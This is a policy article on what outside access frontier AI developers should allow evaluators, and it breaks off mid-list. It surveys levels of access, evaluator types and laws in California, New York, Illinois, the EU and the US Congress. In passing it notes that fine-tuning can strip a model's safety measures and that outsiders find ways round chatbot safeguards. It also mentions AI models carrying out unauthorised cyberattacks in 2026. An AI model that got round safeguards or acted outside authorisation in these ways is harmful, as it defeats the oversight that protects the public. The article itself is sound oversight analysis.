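# Minimal baseline or extended audit access: what frontier AI developers should be required to allow

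## What evaluation, audit and access mean

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and most publish some account of the results. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how far outsiders should be able to check that account and whether the law should require companies to let them.

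Suppose a company claims that its new model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", an example from a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. If the law only requires the company to publish its test results, its own staff choose the tests, run them, write the report and decide how much to disclose about the method. If the law requires the company to admit outsiders, another team runs its own tests on the model, reads the internal results, including any left out of the report, and can ask for the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Both approaches may lead to the same conclusion, but the outside inspection should give readers better grounds for believing it. It also takes up staff time and exposes company secrets to more people.

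Developers already publish information about their safety practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, explains how the company's safety and security practices line up with new rules in California and the European Union. Inspection is rarer, and people use the words for it loosely.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, separates three activities. An evaluation is anything that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. For example, an evaluator might give the model questions about laboratory protocols and count the correct answers. The score alone does not show whether the company has described its model honestly.

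Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true. If the company reported 40% on the laboratory questions, a verifier can rerun them with the same prompts and scoring and check whether the result is 40%. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the verifier may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, and that some difference will remain even then because models give varying answers to the same prompt.

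An audit is broader than either. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor of the biological weapons claim would ask whether the laboratory questions measured the right thing, since a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general microbiology. The auditor would also ask what danger threshold the company had set in its safety framework (its published plan for handling severe risks), and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for work that draws on non-public information, and they grade such audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each can justify.

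Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe audits more broadly, as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet given criteria. By this description, a team that only questions a chatbot from outside may still be auditing it. They also complain that calls for audits often don't specify what the auditor may see. The complaint seems fair, because a rule that required "an audit" without specifying access could require very little.

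### First, second and third parties

People with very different ties to the developer can run the same test. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by those ties. In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff do the testing, as with the chemical and biological tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described in their reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared those reports with a common reporting standard and found that each gave useful details that the others left out.

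Second-party evaluators are outsiders under contract with the developer. Before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test the model with their own methods in areas including deception and offensive cybersecurity. Any that worked under contract with OpenAI were second parties. Longpre and Appel define a third party as someone who has no contract with the developer, such as a university researcher who finds a way round a public chatbot's safeguards and reports it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a later paper on reporting flaws, uses the same categories and lists the advantages of third parties, including their number, their freedom from conflicts of interest and how quickly they can respond to new problems.

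Most writing about access to unreleased models uses "third party" more broadly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the term to any organisation distinct from the developer, whether or not they have a contract. This broad use is understandable, because someone who has no agreement with the company can generally test only the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that the company knows its systems from the inside but has an interest in the verdict, while outsiders without that interest often see too little to judge the risk. An evaluator who wants to see more usually needs the developer's permission, which itself creates a tie between them.

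### What the evaluator gets to see

The usual terms for levels of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from software testing. Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits and added a category for everything that surrounds the model.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, much as a customer does. This is enough to find out whether the model will answer a particular dangerous question. One harmful answer proves that the failure exists, but even a thousand harmless answers can't rule it out, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The evaluator also can't easily tell why a harmful answer didn't appear. The model may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Developers can remove some of this doubt by supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version not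 trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still class this as black-box access because the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

Black-box access is limited, but it provides direct evidence about a system, which no description of the system can. For that reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper also notes that it carries less risk than stronger forms of access.

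Grey-box access adds some internal information, often output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Suppose a model would produce one particular dangerous answer, word for word, once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who draws 100 samples has about a 99% chance of missing it. If the tester can read the probability of each token in that answer, they can multiply them to calculate how likely the answer is, without the enormous number of attempts that sampling alone would need.

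Many lists of grey-box material also include the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer. It can help a tester tell whether a model could not do a task or declined to do it. Neither probabilities nor reasoning text can establish which internal computation produced the answer. The text is not a reliable guide because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to be faithful to the reasoning behind them, as Casper and colleagues report from earlier research.

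White-box access lets an evaluator work with a model's weights and read its activations. The weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to any input, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The activations are the intermediate values the model computes while it processes a particular input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference, and this result is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than any number of transcripts.

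Full white-box access includes fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of new examples. An evaluator can use fine-tuning to test whether a model that refuses dangerous requests is still capable of fulfilling them. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. But an evaluator with only the weights cannot find out which documents the model learned its chemistry from, or whether the company knew of the problem and released the model anyway.

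Those questions need outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation, logs, the findings of internal tests, and the staff who can explain them. The amount can vary widely. At the low end, Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI once gave the evaluation organisation METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the high end, an evaluator might read the full internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards. Documents can show whether the developer saw a warning and what it did next, but not how the model will respond to an untested input. The Frontier Model Forum also observes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what is running.

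Researchers draw the borders between these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to raw chain of thought as black-box, but Hurel and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Both groups classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, although the older scheme treats it as outside-the-box access. A contract or law that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what that access includes.

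### Time, computing power and the right to publish

What evaluators can learn about a model depends on how much time they have, as well as how much of the model they can see. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a few days, a team can run its existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but it usually cannot design new tests, build software that lets the model work through long tasks, or repeat a failed run. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version the evaluators studied may not be the one released to the public.

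Limits on the number of queries matter because an evaluator with too few answers cannot tell a real difference from chance. Computing power also limits what an evaluator can do, since somebody has to pay for the machines used to fine-tune a model or repeat a large set of tests.

Access to an organisation also comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval emails, records of how much computing power went into each training run, signed statements from management, interviews with executives and with the employees who run particular processes, attendance at meetings, and casual conversation with staff. It also matters which models evaluators can test, because a developer may use a powerful system internally for months without releasing it, and an evaluator with rights over released products only would never test it. Outsiders may also want checkpoints, the saved versions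 of a model from different points in its training, to see when an ability first appeared.

An evaluator with full access may still have little freedom to publish its findings. Brundage and colleagues write that when outside assessments use non-public information, bespoke contracts typically set the terms, the public rarely sees those contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and what is removed before publication. It can matter more to the public than the depth of access, since outsiders learn little from a thorough inspection if the results can't be published.

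Casper and colleagues, who criticize shallow audits, hold that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise asks assessors to disclose the system they tested, the tools it could use, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results.

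### How deep, and at which companies

The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues also agree that outside work should add to developers' own testing, not replace it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. The disagreement is over what the law should require, and it involves two questions that people easily confuse.

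Audit access raises two separate questions, how far inside a company outsiders should be able to go and whether every frontier developer has to let them in. A person could consistently want deep inspection at the two or three leading companies and only publication everywhere else, or a light outside test at every developer and deep inspection at none. But the answers affect each other. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only willing companies submit to inspection, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the weakest ones.

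Supporters of a minimal baseline want the law to require developers to publish a safety framework and report test results and serious incidents, without giving outsiders a general right of inspection. Supporters of extended access want every frontier developer to give outside evaluators access to its models, records and staff that goes well beyond what the public product reveals. Others take an intermediate position and would match the access to the risk and the question being investigated. A minor update might get a black-box test, while a model with a leap in dangerous abilities might get a far deeper one. Charnock and colleagues propose graded access levels of this kind.

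## What frontier developers are required to do today

As of early December 2026, no American law in force gives outside evaluators a right to inspect a frontier developer. California requires the largest companies to publish information about their safety practices, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits, starting in 2028. The European Commission can demand access to a model on a case-by-case basis. The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, and Congress has not passed any of several competing bills.

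### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Every company that trains such a model has some duties, but most apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

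The final text of the Act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, a company must explain how it sets danger thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. The company must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, though the Act does not require it to hire any.

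When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish much less, mainly basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

The company in the earlier example claims that its model can't meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons. If it is a large developer, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of any assessment of that risk made under its framework. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. If the claim is materially false, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, unless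 the company made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Outsiders would struggle to find out that the claim is false, because the Act gives them no right to rerun the tests or read the full results. An employee might come forward, and the Act protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. That protection is useful, but it depends on somebody inside the company noticing the problem and being willing to report it.

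State officials see a little more than the public does. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The Act defines these incidents narrowly, counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or bodily injury. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covered the unauthorised cyberattacks that AI models carried out in 2026.

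New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended Act with California's law as laws under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. The Act differs from California's law mainly in its deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours, and its maximum penalty, which is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to give outside evaluators access.

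### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party. Much of its wording, including the definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk, follows California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

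The company hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on what the auditor finds. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to model weights, interviews with staff or computing power for new tests. An auditor could argue that some of these are "materials reasonably necessary", but would have to persuade the company, which is also its client.

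The audit is also limited to whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for frameworks and disclosure. Suppose the company's framework promises a multiple-choice test on pathogens before each release. The auditor can check that staff ran the test, that the published summary matches the full results, and that the people who approved the release had seen those results. If so, the company should pass on this point, even if the test is a poor measure of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal wider problems, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

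The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor has to describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should at least learn how deep the inspection went. But the company makes the redactions, and it also redacts the copies it sends to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

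Illinois's requirements for large developers have not yet taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and meet the whistleblower rules from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The first published audits will therefore probably appear during 2028. A federal law could change these requirements before then, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own if the federal regime includes audits that are at least as strict.

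California lawmakers have also drafted two bills that deal with auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, meet independence standards, and answer for misconduct reported by the public. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Neither bill is in force, and neither was designed to make frontier developers give auditors access. They could still matter to Illinois, which requires competent auditors but has no licensing system to identify them.

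### The European Commission's power to look

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest rules for these models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

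Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself. It may do so if a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API (the connection other software uses to reach the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

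This goes well beyond the American state laws. The Commission picks the evaluators, and they can test the model as well as read about it. The fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Act allowed the Commission to impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

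But the Commission has no duty to evaluate every frontier model, or to evaluate any model before release. The wording also leaves unclear how far the access extends. "Further appropriate technical means" might include fine-tuning the model or reading its activations, but a company could argue that the Commission's question did not require either.

Routine outside testing in Europe depends more on the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but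 it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

The company chooses the evaluators and initially decides what they see. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. If a company offered a week of black-box queries to the finished product, and an evaluator replied that they needed at least a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought, the Code has no list that would settle the dispute.

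It is more specific about monitoring after release. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards, but the number of evaluators and the extent of their access only have to be "adequate".

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security took a lighter, voluntary approach. It tells federal agencies to design a scheme that developers can join if they wish. A developer that joins would let the government examine some of its frontier models first, for as long as 30 days, before any other trusted partner received them. The order makes clear that it creates no compulsory licence, preclearance or permit, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Neither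 California nor New York requires developers to give government testers access to unreleased models.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation.

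The Accord publicly commits the leading companies to the idea that outsiders should check their work. But it has no legal force, so each signatory can still decide how much its external auditor sees. One company could show its auditor its internal test results and another could offer a briefing, and both could say they had kept to the Accord.

### Bills before Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released earlier in the summer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as covering subjects from AI literacy to international standards, with a three-year limit on state regulation. The sponsors then removed the frontier rules from the draft and introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July.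 Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier takes on the duties of those below it. Developers in the lowest tier, which covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish reports on new models and report incidents. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, because it includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

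The middle tier covers companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The Illinois audit is similar, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not pass the audit by meeting an easy standard it wrote for itself.

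The top tier, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face the deepest inspection. Each company would have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own plan, and reasonable verifiers could disagree.

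According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The summary does not mention a right to test the model. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Breaking the audit or verification rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million.

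The company would choose its verifier from those the government had licensed. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods for approval and demonstrate independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict that ordinary contractors don't have, because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The exception would be if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act.

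Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors for the bill, from both parties, by mid-November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. CCIA, which campaigns for a single national standard, was not among them.

The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. But on 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand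 incident reporting and add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early, private and based on a policy framework that the company published in June. Under that framework, the rules would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly income from AI or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report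 an imminent danger.

The draft closely resembles the FRONTIER Act but would give the government less power to act on what evaluators found. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A frontier developer has thus proposed compulsory outside review of itself and its competitors, though the value of that review would depend on what the evaluators could see.

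Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

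The company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The review would take place before release, while an annual audit may not. But the agency would look only at a few named dangers, and because the bill ties the review to release, the company could use the model internally before the review.

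In November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring also lists proposals that would require a working shutdown mechanism or prohibit certain models. These bills mainly concern when a model must be stopped. Someone would have to establish that a model had reached that point, so a ban might require deeper inspection than a disclosure law does.

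### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills reach a vote, so Trahan may no longer need Obernolte's agreement to advance her version in the House. Committees will also be able to issue subpoenas, which could reveal some company records before any new law passes, but only where a committee chooses to investigate.

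The new majorities are too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act will have to reintroduce them.

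Democrats haven't settled on a plan either. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into final legislation or whether federal rules should override state rules. The question of state rules may be harder to settle, because a company might accept deeper audits in exchange for a single set of national rules, but Trahan's revised bill would require the audits and leave stronger state laws in place.

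The state laws remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more states, so other legislatures may copy Illinois before Congress acts.

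The table sets the main instruments side by side. The last three rows are proposals, and the FRONTIER Act appears in its July version.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What is published | What outsiders may inspect | Who chooses them | Penalty | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Nothing by right | No inspectors | Up to $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
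| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Framework and risk disclosures | Nothing by right | No inspectors | Up to $1m, then $3m | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Materials "reasonably necessary" to check compliance | The company | Up to $1m, then $3m | Partly 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | No duty to publish the Commission's evaluation | The model, including source code, at the Commission's request | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m | Fines from 2 August 2026 |
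| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk | "Appropriate" access for external evaluators | The company | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply | Published July 2025 |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | No legal duty | Models, by government, for up to 30 days | The government | None | Signed 2 June 2026 |
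| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | No legal duty | Whatever the company allows | In practice, the company | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audit reports | At the largest companies, unredacted records at any time | The company, from licensed verifiers | Up to $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order | Not passed |
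| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models plus a revenue or spending test | Safety plans and reports on new models | Regular review of developers and models | Evaluators must register with the Commerce Department | A court can halt a model | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | Information goes to the NSA | Models, training information and safety tests, before release | The government | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Not passed |

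### What no instrument in force guarantees

As of early December 2026, no rule in force guarantees that anyone outside a frontier developer will examine a new model before its release. In California, a company can release a model based on its own tests alone, as long as it publishes a summary and says how much outsiders were involved. The European Commission may never ask to see the model. The Code of Practice comes closest to a guarantee, but it binds only companies that have signed it, and a signatory that can't find a suitable evaluator may go ahead without one.

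Even when outsiders evaluate a model, no rule in force sets a minimum depth of access or gives the evaluator a right to publish the findings unedited. The Illinois audits will not change this in 2028, because the company will still redact the report. The rules are weakest for models that a company uses internally and has not released. In California, a company that assesses the catastrophic risk of such use must send the state a summary, but its own staff write it and no outsider has a right to check it against the model.

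## The case that a minimal baseline is enough

Most supporters of a minimal baseline accept that outside evaluators can be useful but object to compulsory inspection. They think the law should only require disclosure and penalize false statements, and that the company should decide when outsiders come in and what they see. The Trump administration asks for less and has so far relied on voluntary measures.

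On 29 September 2026, the day he and six executives signed the White House Accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He added that the United States was "leading by a lot", that the companies had agreed to regulate themselves, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. If he is right about all of this, new safety rules would slow the country down and add little protection.

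Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials were also sceptical of the groups best suited to do the inspecting, because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The Accord nevertheless asks each company to work with an independent external auditor, so the administration now seems to accept outside checks as long as they are voluntary.

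Critics reply that a company's interests can differ from the public's. A company that skips a month of testing gets its product out sooner, while other people would bear much of the harm if the model proved dangerous. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center similarly blames competition between developers for unsafe decisions and calls for regulation and legal liability. The Justice Department can help only if somebody has broken a law, and usually only afterwards. Self-policing would be enough only if companies spent as much on safety as the public would want, even when a rival was about to release a better model.

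### How California dropped its audits

California's legislators chose disclosure after a stronger bill failed. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. "This Bill is not about liability, it's about transparency," he told a hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

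SB 53 included an audit requirement for a time. An Assembly committee added it in July 2025 despite objections from technology companies, then approved the bill 9 to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would have started in 2030, which the committee said would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

By early September, amendments had removed the requirement. Legislative staff recorded the change in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) but gave no reason for it. They also listed a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a new exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and the removal of whistleblower protections for contractors.

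Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the removal of the audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written just after they were removed, describes companies complaining, mostly in Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the removal, but nothing in the staff analysis suggests that legislators had found audits ineffective. The episode shows that a disclosure law was easier to pass, but it is only weak evidence that disclosure is enough.

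Even without the audits, three trade associations (CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments unnecessary, objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They therefore wanted a lower baseline than the one California adopted.

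### Promises the law can enforce

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that disclosure could work without inspection. A large developer would publish its framework and certify that it was following it, and lying about this would be illegal. Existing whistleblower protections would then apply to employees who reported a lie, because they would be reporting a violation of law. The government could concentrate on deliberate misconduct instead of checking every company.

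The company that claims its model can't meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons might promise in its framework that experienced biologists will test the model before each release. If the company skips the test and certifies that it followed the framework, it has broken the law. The published promise may also matter in a private lawsuit. Transformer points out that judges and juries could use such policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development.

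The main weakness of this argument is that it depends on somebody discovering the lie. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company at the law's $500 million threshold. If the company had a one in ten chance of getting caught, its expected fine for a violation would be at most $100,000. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost it far more, but they too depend on discovery. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, so the law leaves many potential witnesses unprotected.

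A company can also make its promises vague or weaken them later. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that all three leading developers have retreated from or got around their safety promises over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The group campaigns for stronger federal rules, so readers may want to check the individual cases. But its point about the law is sound, because a ban on false statements doesn't stop a company from openly lowering its standards.

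Enforcement could still work well if frameworks contained precise promises, if people who noticed a breach were free to report it, and if the company lost more from exposure than it had saved by the breach. California's law meets some of these conditions, but largely lets companies decide how precise their promises are.

### What developers know about their own models

Supporters of a minimal baseline also argue that the people who built a model are best placed to judge it. Developers know how they trained the model, which tests it has already failed and which odd results came from faulty software. An outsider may spend a week rediscovering this. Supporters conclude that developers should decide when outside help is worth having.

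The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the industry's fullest account of what that help might involve. It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate" and gives it three purposes:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold.
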